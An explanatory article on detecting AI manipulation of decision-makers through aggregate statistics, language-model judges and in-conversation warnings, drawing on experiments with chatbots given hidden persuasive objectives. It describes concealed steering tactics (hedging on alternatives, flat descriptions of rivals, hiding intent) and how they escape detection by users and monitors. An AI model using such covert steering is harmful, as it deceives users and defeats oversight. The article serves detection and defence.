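# Detecting AI manipulation of human decision-makers from patterns across many conversations and recommendations

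## What counts as manipulating a decision-maker

An AI assistant's advice can favour one option too slightly for anyone to notice in a single conversation and still change, over a year, what an organisation buys or whom it hires. Researchers and auditors therefore look for such a lean by examining many conversations and recommendations together and comparing them with what an impartial adviser would have produced. Whether a pattern they find counts as manipulation depends on how the word is defined, and researchers disagree about the definition.

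Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant a hundred times in a year which of four suppliers should get an order. Every answer comes with reasons, such as that Supplier A delivers sooner, or costs slightly more but has fewer returns. A colleague who checked any one answer would find it defensible. On the merits, Supplier A should have come first in about 25 cases, but the assistant put it first in 34. Nobody can tell which nine or so recommendations were wrong, because many of the hundred were close calls, and in a close call it is easy to find a good reason for either side.

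Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work tends to overlook cases of this kind. A bias that recurs across an institution's decisions leaves no single output that an investigator can copy and inspect, as they could with a dangerous answer. Their position paper names mechanisms worth investigating but does not measure how often they operate.

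### Steering, manipulation and their neighbours

Steering is a measurable bias in advice or choices toward one option, whatever its cause or intent. If the nine extra orders are not due to chance, the assistant steered the manager toward Supplier A. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that moves a person's belief or choice toward an aim by means that are hidden from the person or bypass their judgement.

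Published definitions differ mainly in whether they stress concealment or damage to reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats damage to reasoning as essential, in which the manipulator deliberately circumvents a person's capacity to deliberate by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and targeting of individuals among the marks of manipulation, but does not require an act to show all of them.

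Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, in which the adviser is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. An assistant that openly argued for Supplier A on the strength of its delivery record would be persuading. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as contentious among researchers. One reason is that true statements can be used to manipulate. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about real recent crashes. An assistant could do the same with Supplier B's two late deliveries.

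Several innocent explanations would also produce the nine orders, or something like them.

Honest error and statistical bias are both forms of steering, but neither is manipulation. An assistant makes an honest error when it misreads a delivery date or confuses two part numbers. Such mistakes usually affect all the suppliers and roughly cancel out, but not always. An out-of-date price list for Supplier B will favour its rivals every time the assistant consults it. Statistical bias is a persistent lean that comes from the data or the method, with no aim behind it. If the model's training text contains far more praise of Supplier A because it is the older and better-known firm, the model may rank it first in close cases simply because it is familiar.

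Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, differs because it depends on the user's own preferences. A sycophantic system will praise Supplier A to a manager who has let slip that he likes it, and Supplier B to a colleague who prefers B. Comparing what the two managers hear would therefore help to separate sycophancy from a tilt toward one supplier. Sycophancy can still overlap with manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained to win human approval has an incentive to win it by any available means. Flattery that keeps a customer coming back also serves an aim that the customer may not see.

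### Four features, and who can observe them

Carroll and colleagues survey possible definitions of manipulation by AI systems rather than offering a single one, and find that they vary along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They define the terms so that they apply to software because they are concerned with systems that learn to manipulate without any designer wanting it.

A system has an **incentive** for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. To find incentives, an analyst can draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the quantity that training maximises. If a path runs from the decisions to the reward through the manager's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs. The diagram for an assistant whose training rewarded accepted recommendations would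 contain such a path. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and a system without one could in principle behave manipulatively by accident.

**Intent** is meant to capture whether the system reliably acts on its incentives, so that a systematic pattern directed at an outcome can be separated from a chance event. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about minds or moral status.

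**Covertness** is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition of manipulation. On their account, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

**Harm** can be defined by a counterfactual test, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Not everyone would include harm in the definition of manipulation. Defaults on organ-donor forms exploit inertia and change how many people register. One can call that a beneficial manipulation, or object that it does harm simply by bypassing people's deliberation.

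Of these criteria, harm is the easiest for someone outside the company to assess, given outcome data. An auditor with the firm's invoices can compare what it paid, and how many parts it sent back, with an estimate of the results under a neutral adviser. An outsider can only partly assess covertness, because the conversation record shows whether the assistant disclosed a commercial tie to Supplier A, but not what the manager understood. Asking him is unreliable because people misjudge how systems work and because the question itself encourages him to say yes.

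Evidence of incentives comes mostly from documents. Investigators may be able to obtain a sponsorship contract, but they usually can't obtain details of the training set-up, and a company has little reason to help outsiders demonstrate something that would embarrass it. Intent is the hardest to establish, because the formal tests for it generally require access to the system's objective and its internal model of the world. In one proposed test that relies on behaviour instead, the investigator changes the circumstances so that the old advice would no longer have its effect, then watches whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

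Some experimental evidence suggests that covertness matters in practice, not only in definitions. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective, and gave some of them an interface that exposed the model's tactics and incentives during the conversation. Those participants shifted their beliefs toward the model's objective 78% less than the others. The interface also explained how the tactics might do harm, so the loss of concealment may not explain the whole difference. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases.

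### The legal test in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines prohibited manipulation, and violations carry penalties. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that relies on subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result, the person must take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group.

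According to the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), all of these conditions must hold at once, with a plausible causal link between technique, distortion and harm. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission reads it as covering a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it, and cites Carroll and colleagues in support. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

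So the legal test and the academic one treat intent in much the same way. They part company over harm, and a well-meant hidden nudge shows where. The Commission's own example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. On the Carroll axes the chatbot is covert and presumably directed at its goal, and whether it manipulates depends on whether bypassing someone's judgement is itself a harm. Akbulut and colleagues would say that it is. They distinguish process harm, which manipulation always does because it subverts deliberation, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person ends up worse off. The smoker suffers the first without the second. Under Article 5(1)(a) the chatbot is lawful, because the discomfort of giving up cigarettes is temporary and the benefit outweighs it. (If the smoker had knowingly agreed to the technique, the puzzle would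 mostly disappear, since both approaches give weight to informed consent.)

A smaller disagreement concerns people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. The Commission holds that the ban also protects them, while Carroll and colleagues would classify such cases as coercion.

The purchasing manager's case shows the opposite problem with a harm threshold. Suppose a hidden sponsorship deal lies behind the nine orders, and each order cost the firm a few hundred euros too much. This looks like manipulation on all four axes. But the recital that explains the ban, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts financial interests only where the adverse impact is "sufficiently important". The Commission says that the cumulative effect of many actions and the number of people affected bear on how serious a harm is, but that the individual effects should also be material and significant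 in each case. A few hundred euros seems unlikely to pass that test, however many firms paid it. No regulator has clarified the matter. The ban became enforceable in August 2025, and about a year after the prohibitions first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

### Counting sessions and choosing a baseline

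Anyone looking for the nine orders must decide what to count. A session is one continuous conversation between a person and an AI system. A recommendation is a piece of advice in a session that names or ranks an option, so one session may contain several or none. Aggregate monitoring means looking for patterns across many sessions, recommendations or decisions.

Every such search needs a baseline, which is the rate or behaviour expected without steering. In the manager's case, it was the 25 orders that Supplier A deserved. That figure might come from a panel of buyers who rank the same bids without knowing the suppliers' names, or from the manager's own record before he had the assistant, and the two will not agree. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem with systems that recommend posts or videos, where "no recommender" could mean random order, newest first, a competitor's system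 or no platform at all. People also change their minds without any manipulation, often for the better, so a person's starting point makes a poor baseline. A panel can mislead too, because if it cared only about price, an assistant that gave proper weight to reliability would appear to be steering.

### Four shapes in time

Influence can be spread over sessions in different ways, and the way it is spread largely decides which count will reveal it.

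The manager's case is a constant small tilt, in which the AI leans slightly the same way in every close call. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a taxonomy of the long-term effects of chatbots, describes persuasive pressure spread so thinly across sessions that detectors that check one session at a time miss it. Because the tilt doesn't change from month to month, the only evidence of it is the total across many recommendations.

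In a gradual escalation with one person, the assistant earns trust in early sessions and uses it in later ones. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and tailors its reassurance to them. The evidence of escalation is in the order of events, which a total would discard. The length of the relationship also matters because influence accumulates over time and can grow with repeated exposure, as Gausen says in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute.

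Influence aimed at a few people barely shows in an average. If an assistant advises a hundred managers equally often and raises Supplier A's share by 30 percentage points for only the two newest, the average rises by 0.6 points. Searching subgroups may reveal the effect, but Li and colleagues note that a badly designed subgroup analysis can produce false findings. For legal purposes, the Commission normally judges a technique by its likely effect on an average member of the affected group, but it lets authorities consider specific individuals when the manipulation is closely personalised.

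Finally, an assistant may manipulate only a few important decisions. It could advise impartially on ninety-nine orders for gloves and printer paper, then unfairly favor Supplier A on the hundredth, a five-year contract for steel. This would add at most one to the number of times it recommended Supplier A. A monitor who weighted recommendations by the money at stake would be more likely to notice, though a single contract is weak evidence of manipulation.

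### What the count leaves open

A well-run aggregate test can show that the assistant steered decisions. Calling this manipulation requires a further judgement about how and why the steering happened. The same 34 orders could result from a secret commission, an outdated price list, a famous brand name in the training data, or a manager whose preferences the assistant had learned to echo. Telling these causes apart requires other evidence, such as documents or experiments that remove one suspected influence at a time.

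Manipulation can also occur without steering the overall pattern of decisions. If an assistant frightened the manager into choosing the supplier who deserved the order anyway, it would have manipulated him without changing the totals. Attempts at manipulation also sometimes fail. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A monitor who counts only outcomes will therefore miss some manipulation, but much of the manipulative language they could count instead may have had no effect on anyone.

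## What one conversation can show

Collecting hundreds of sessions takes time and access, so an investigator would rather catch manipulation in the conversation where it happens. Either the person taking the advice or software that reads the text could do this. The software may be a classifier trained on labelled examples or a language-model judge, which is a language model asked to label another system's output. People mostly fail to notice steering. Software detects more of it, but also flags so many harmless conversations that most of its flags would be wrong wherever manipulation is rare.

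### What users notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about users. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. Whenever the software retrieved books for them, it randomly marked a fifth of the results as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and a shopper under no influence would pick one about 20% of the time. Any excess over that baseline that chance can't explain is steering.

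Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page without labelling them. The second was a chat assistant that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the assistant was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these added an upfront warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in another the assistant was also told to hide what it was doing.

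| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with open persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The search engine's 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, and switching from search to chat made no reliable difference. Instructing the assistant to persuade had a large effect, which was about the same for all five language models that ran the assistant, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

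The average detection scores are low mostly because participants who noticed no bias scored zero. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. Their score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Under concealed persuasion, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, but 68% of the books this group named were sponsored. So people can often identify a push once they suspect one, but they mostly lack a reason to suspect it. Under concealed persuasion, about 21 more people in every hundred chose a sponsored book than would be expected by chance.

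Customer satisfaction would not have revealed the bias either. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference among the five versions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuasion groups. They take this as a sign that the assistants had really convinced people. But readers may also have lost little by giving way to the assistant, because every sponsored book in the chat versions was one of the five closest matches to their request. The purchasing manager with four decent suppliers is in a similar position, so a low rate of complaints from him would be weak evidence that his assistant was impartial.

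The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and "Sponsored" tags, a drop small enough to be chance. Detection rose only to 35.1%, even though the label was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the assistant's arguments.

Those arguments were lopsided, which is hard to see from inside the conversation. The researchers sorted the assistants' tactics into eleven kinds and measured how much more often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Under open persuasion, superlatives and emotional praise appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. The strongest predictor of success was hedging, or attaching caveats and warnings to the other books, followed by describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way and then by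 personalised appeals. Praise did not predict success, but it was nearly universal, so the data could hardly have shown an effect. The assistants also chose their tactics in response to each shopper, so these are associations and may partly reflect which shoppers were easy to persuade.

If the associations are causal, they help explain why so few people noticed. Enthusiasm for a recommended product is normal in a shop, and a shopper who reads a short, dull description of a rival book cannot know that the assistant could have written a longer, better one. When assistants persuaded openly, their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Assistants told to conceal their purpose reduced that gap to 29 words and almost stopped underselling the alternatives, but they kept most of the hedging, the tactic that best predicted a sale.

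The e-book experiment involved a cheap purchase and one session per person, but steering has also worked when more was at stake. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied people making financial and emotional decisions with an assistant that had a hidden objective. According to the summary in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, participants shifted toward harmful options, and a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological strategies. An investigator who obtained such an assistant's instructions might therefore find a goal but no tactics.

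### Software that reads the text

Software can read every conversation, and its operator can tell it what to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how much being told what to look for matters. They defined ten categories of what they call hidden intentions, including commercial, political and emotional manipulation, false claims of expertise, invented consensus ("most people think..."), strategic vagueness, and flattery that mirrors the user's beliefs. A few categories, such as insecure programming advice and over-cautious refusals, fit the definition of manipulation only loosely.

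For each category, the researchers had ChatGPT generate 400 prompts and small language models answer them, with the behaviour deliberately switched on in half of the cases. Every reply therefore had a known correct label, which real conversation records lack. Human annotators checked a tenth of the data.

Trained classifiers did poorly. They tended to learn the topic in which a tactic appeared during training, so in several categories detection fell sharply when the same tactic appeared in a new setting. They also flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones.

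Language-model judges did better, especially when Srivastav and colleagues told them which tactic to look for. When the researchers named the tactic, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless replies and missed 12% of the manipulative ones. When they asked only whether a reply was manipulative in any way, it wrongly flagged 19% and missed 20%. Other judges' errors were less balanced. Without a named tactic, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but flagged 66% of the harmless ones.

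When GPT-4.1 was given all ten definitions at once, it missed only 9%, but its false alarms rose to 29%. The newer GPT-5.4, with no category named, was not clearly better. It raised fewer false alarms (10%) but missed more (27%). Models released since then may do better. Some of the false alarms should not count against the judges, because a reply that the researchers had labelled harmless with respect to one tactic could contain another. But Srivastav and colleagues also found many flags on replies that were entirely benign.

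Investigators sometimes know which category of manipulation to look for, as when a regulator follows up a complaint about sponsored products. Someone checking whether an assistant manipulates its users in any way, without a specific category in mind, has to accept higher error rates.

The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on where the operator sets the threshold. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, a small study with simulated users, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) asked a judge whether an assistant was manipulative. When the judge had to answer yes or no, it almost never accused a benign assistant, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 and the threshold was set at 2, it missed 20%. Assistants that planned their strategy before the conversation received lower manipulation scores, and the simulated users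 complied with them more often. Simulated users may not behave like people, but skill at influencing someone plausibly goes with skill at escaping notice.

All the manipulative replies in the Srivastav experiment were overt, and each conversation was a single question and answer. Manipulation by the purchasing manager's assistant is much harder to detect because each of its answers is defensible, so even a judge that read every sentence correctly would have nothing to flag.

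### Why most flags would be wrong

Half of the replies in that experiment were manipulative. The share is presumably much smaller in ordinary use, so a flag would be more likely to be a false alarm, even if the judge performed as well as it did in the test.

Let *p* be the prevalence, which is the share of all conversations that are manipulative. Let *d* be the share of manipulative conversations that the judge flags, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Among *N* conversations, *pN* are manipulative, and the judge flags *dpN* of them. The remaining (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are manipulative, so it equals the correct flags divided by all the flags:

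precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged conversation is manipulative. With no category named, GPT-4.1 flags 80% of manipulative conversations (*d*) and 19% of harmless ones (*f*). If one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, a million conversations include 1,000 manipulative ones, and the judge flags 800 of them. It also flags 189,810 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 800 of the 190,610 flags are therefore correct, or about 1 in 240. An analyst who spent five minutes on each flag would work roughly twenty hours for each manipulative conversation found.

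The same calculation for other judges, using the error rates that Srivastav and colleagues measured without a named category, gives these approximate figures:

| Judge | Manipulative replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Correct flags if 1% are manipulative | Correct flags if 0.1% are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1 in 68 | 1 in 670 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 240 |
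| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 1 in 15 | 1 in 140 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 60% | 4% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 68 |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1 in 7 | 1 in 63 |

When manipulation is rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. The judge that catches almost everything produces the least useful flags, and o3, which misses half of the manipulation, produces the most useful ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a judge that catches 80% of manipulation would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, or one mistake in every 1,250 harmless conversations, for half of its flags to be right. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* harmless cases could still have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. A judge would therefore need a perfect record on about 3,750 harmless conversations to rule out a rate above 0.08%, so a small study that finds zero false positives can't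 show that a judge is this accurate.

A harmless conversation is more likely to be flagged the longer it is, if the judge examines each reply separately. If each reply has a 19% chance of a false alarm and the mistakes are independent, 88% of harmless ten-reply conversations would get at least one flag. In practice, mistakes probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure.

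The weak point in this argument is the prevalence, because nobody has a good estimate of it. Srivastav and colleagues tried values of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and they point out that the rate will differ between behaviours. The definition matters too. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a benchmark called DarkBench, which found "dark patterns" such as flattery and brand bias in roughly half of the conversations it examined. At a prevalence of 50%, four in five of GPT-4.1's flags would be right. But a benchmark is not a sample of ordinary use, and a definition broad enough to cover half of all conversations would hardly help an investigator decide which to pursue. (A large batch of unreliable flags can still support an estimate of the prevalence, provided that the error rates are known.)

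The person's final choice is also weak evidence. In the bookshop, people under concealed persuasion chose a sponsored book 40.7% of the time, compared with an expected 20% under no influence. One sponsored purchase is therefore about twice as likely with steering as without it, so seeing one should raise an investigator's estimate of the chance that a shop is secretly steering its customers from, say, 1% to about 2%.

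### Manipulative wording and changed minds

A correct flag is evidence of manipulative wording, but it doesn't establish that the wording changed anyone's mind. Two large studies from March 2026 found that manipulative wording and changes of mind are only weakly related.

In the PUPPET experiment, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each asked a chatbot an everyday question. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive to steer the person in a harmful direction, others had one to steer the person in a beneficial direction, and the rest had none. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Someone who asked whether to start investing, for example, rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

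The researchers then ran four published methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on all the transcripts, and compared the nine resulting scores with how far each person's rating had moved. Eight of the scores had correlations close to zero. The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in how far people's ratings moved. The methods could detect recognisable tactics that had no effect on a person and miss subtle steering that changed their rating a lot.

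Slider ratings are noisy, and noise alone weakens any correlation. But noise can't be the whole explanation here, because language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating directly. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. However, the models had each person's starting rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise, so some of that accuracy may not come from the conversation. Their average errors were 14 to 17 points, while the average shift was only 3.3. According to the paper's abstract, models systematically underestimate how far people move, but the results are more mixed. GPT-4o underestimated the shift, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it, and DeepSeek V3.1 came close to the actual average when it had no personal information about the participant.

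Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, or how often a model tries to manipulate, from efficacy, or whether it succeeds. They measured both in nine experiments, using conversations about public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, with real stakes attached to some of the participants' decisions. Models used manipulative tactics most when explicitly told to, but the experiments found no consistent link between the frequency of manipulative cues and their effect. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's account of the work, King (2026) writes that certain tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes. She adds that success in one domain did not predict success in another, and that the models were least effective on health. A tactic count that worked on investment advice would therefore need to be tested again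 before being used on medical advice.

These results seem to conflict with those from the bookshop, where hedging and perfunctory descriptions did predict what people bought. A difference in method may explain much of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues knew which books were sponsored, so they could compare how an assistant described those books with how it described the others in the same conversation, whereas the detectors in the PUPPET study looked for signs of manipulation in general. A caveat about a novel's slow opening is ordinary, and it becomes suspicious only if the assistant never gives one for sponsored novels.

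### Warnings during the conversation

A detector with poor precision can still be useful if a false alarm does little harm. It would be reckless to accuse a company based on a flag that has a 1 in 240 chance of being right, but the same flag could reasonably trigger a prompt that the user can dismiss with one click. There is some evidence that such prompts change what people do.

In the AI Watchdog experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot, which was scripted to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies. For some participants, a separate classifier read each exchange as it happened. When it detected something suspicious, an animated dog beside the chat barked, and a short prompt named the suspected tactic and invited the person to think again. Participants who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the chatbot's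 steered recommendations, while those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel with worse ratings and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the participants without warnings picked it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings.

Requiring people to type a response to each warning worked no better and may have worked worse. That group followed 63% of the steered recommendations, which was not reliably different from the unaided group's rate. Two versions that taught people about the tactics beforehand also had no reliable effect. But each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

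The successful warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, and the researchers had chosen the flagging rate as their primary outcome. No version of the watchdog raised it significantly, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. More than a third of the chatbot's replies were meant to manipulate, but an operator who relied on user reports would have learned almost nothing from these conversations. It is also unclear whether the warnings made people more discerning or led them to reject whatever the chatbot proposed, because the compliance rate covered only the decisions where the chatbot was steering.

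The classifier's mistakes would matter more outside the laboratory. In the group with dismissible warnings, it raised about four false alarms over the 18 replies that the script left neutral, a rate of 23%, and missed just over one of the ten manipulative replies. About two thirds of its warnings were correct because manipulation was so common in the script. If only one reply in a thousand were manipulative, the same error rates would make about 1 warning in 260 correct, and an honest assistant would trigger about six warnings in 28 replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that people learn to ignore warnings they see too often.

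The DISARM interface, built by Smith and colleagues, gives the user more detail. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply shows the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social), and clicking it highlights the phrase and explains both the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Participants' beliefs shifted by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 with it, which is the 78% reduction mentioned earlier. This is a much stronger result than the bookshop's "Sponsored" labels achieved, and it is consistent with the suggestion that people need to see how an argument is influencing them. But the two experiments measured different things, and no DISARM participants received the opening notice without the tags, so the notice may explain part of the reduction. Even with the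 tags in view, about 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives.

Smith and colleagues made the manipulative chatbot output the name of its tactic before each reply, and displayed that name as the tag. They had first tried a language-model classifier and abandoned it. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The two people who checked the AI Watchdog script agreed with each other far more, at 0.78 on whether a reply was manipulative at all, but that script specified blatant behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtle after early testers saw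 through a cruder version unaided.

A commercial assistant will not disclose its tactics, so a working version of DISARM would have to rely on the kind of classifier that failed in the pilot, and it would mistakenly tag some sound advice. In the experiment, people who saw the tags rated the chatbot as less honest and less reliable, and were less inclined to act on its advice. That was the right response, because the chatbot was manipulating them. No participant talked to an honest assistant, so nobody yet knows how much good advice people would reject because of a mistaken tag.

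## How many conversations reveal a small bias

One recommendation is weak evidence of bias, because an impartial assistant would often have made the same one, but many recommendations together can be strong evidence. The number of sessions an investigator needs depends mostly on the size of the bias. Detecting a bias of one or two percentage points takes thousands of sessions.

### Why weak evidence adds up

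Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one product per session from a catalogue in which a fifth of the products, chosen at random, are sponsored. An impartial assistant should recommend a sponsored product in 20% of sessions, but this one does so in 22%.

In 100 sessions, the bias adds two sponsored recommendations on average. But an impartial assistant's total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so an extra two, half a standard deviation, would not stand out. In 10,000 sessions, the bias adds 200 on average, which is five times the standard deviation of 40.

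In *n* sessions, a bias of size *δ* adds *nδ* recommendations for the favored option, but chance variation grows only with √*n*, because lucky and unlucky sessions partly cancel out. The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows with √*n*. Halving the bias halves this ratio, so detecting the smaller bias equally reliably takes four times as many sessions.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. A sponsored recommendation is 1.1 times as likely from the biased assistant as from the impartial one (22% against 20%), so seeing one multiplies the odds of bias by 1.1. Any other recommendation multiplies them by 0.975. A single recommendation is weak evidence either way, but the factors compound, and a record of 5,340 sessions with 22% sponsored would multiply the odds by almost 700.

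The purchasing manager's record is much shorter. His assistant put Supplier A first 34 times out of 100. An impartial assistant would average 25, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, and would reach 34 or more by chance between 2% and 3% of the time. That is a reason to keep looking, but weak grounds for an accusation.

### The sample a test needs

An investigator who plans a test has to choose two error rates. One is the chance of accusing an impartial assistant, set here at 1%. The other is the chance of missing a real bias of a given size, set here at 10%, which means that the test has 90% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the minimum sample for testing a proportion. With *b* for the baseline rate and *s* for the rate under steering, a test that looks only for an increase needs

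*N* = [ (2.326 × √(*b*(1 − *b*)) + 1.282 × √(*s*(1 − *s*))) / (*s* − *b*) ]²

The two constants come from the normal distribution, which has 1% of its area above 2.326 standard deviations and 10% above 1.282. The first term places the alarm threshold far enough above the baseline that an impartial assistant rarely crosses it. The second leaves enough room above the threshold for a biased assistant to cross it nine times in ten. With a baseline of 20%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

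| Actual rate of sponsored choices | Excess over baseline | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40.7% | 20.7 points | 57 |
| 22% | 2 points | 5,340 |
| 21% | 1 point | 21,100 |
| 20.5% | 0.5 points | 83,900 |

The first row uses the rate at which bookshop customers chose sponsored titles under concealed persuasion. Fifty-seven sessions would be enough to detect the bias in such a shop, even though most of its customers noticed nothing. For a rise to 22%, the alarm threshold in 5,340 sessions is about 1,136 sponsored recommendations, compared with an average of 1,068 for an impartial assistant.

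These figures use a normal approximation, which is least accurate for small samples. A correction that NIST also describes adds 1/(*s* − *b*) sessions, which raises the 57 to 62 and leaves the 21,100 almost unchanged. The choice of error rates matters more. With a 5% chance of a false accusation and 80% power, about 10,000 sessions would be enough to detect a one-point rise.

The formula also helps interpret a negative result, such as the 22.4% for the bookshop's search engine. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 people in that group, so a test at the error rates used here would reliably detect only a rise to about 27.5% or more. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 18.3% to 26.5%, so the search engine may have had no effect, or one several times larger than the two points in this example.

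These calculations assume that the investigator fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If a monitor tests after every new batch, the result is more likely to cross the threshold by chance. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) raises this problem for deployed systems. The table also describes an average across all users, which would dilute a bias aimed at only a few.

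### When the same people keep coming back

The calculation treats sessions as independent, but sessions with the same person tend to be similar. Suppose the list of sponsored books stays fixed for months and happens to contain many thrillers. An impartial assistant will repeatedly recommend sponsored books to someone who reads only thrillers, and almost never to someone who reads poetry. Twenty sessions with the thriller reader therefore provide much less evidence about bias than twenty sessions with different people.

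Statisticians measure this resemblance by the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between users. At *ρ* = 0, a user's sessions are no more alike than sessions from different users, and at *ρ* = 1 they are identical. If the average rate is 20%, a correlation of 0.1 means that individual users' rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which is plausible for people with settled tastes.

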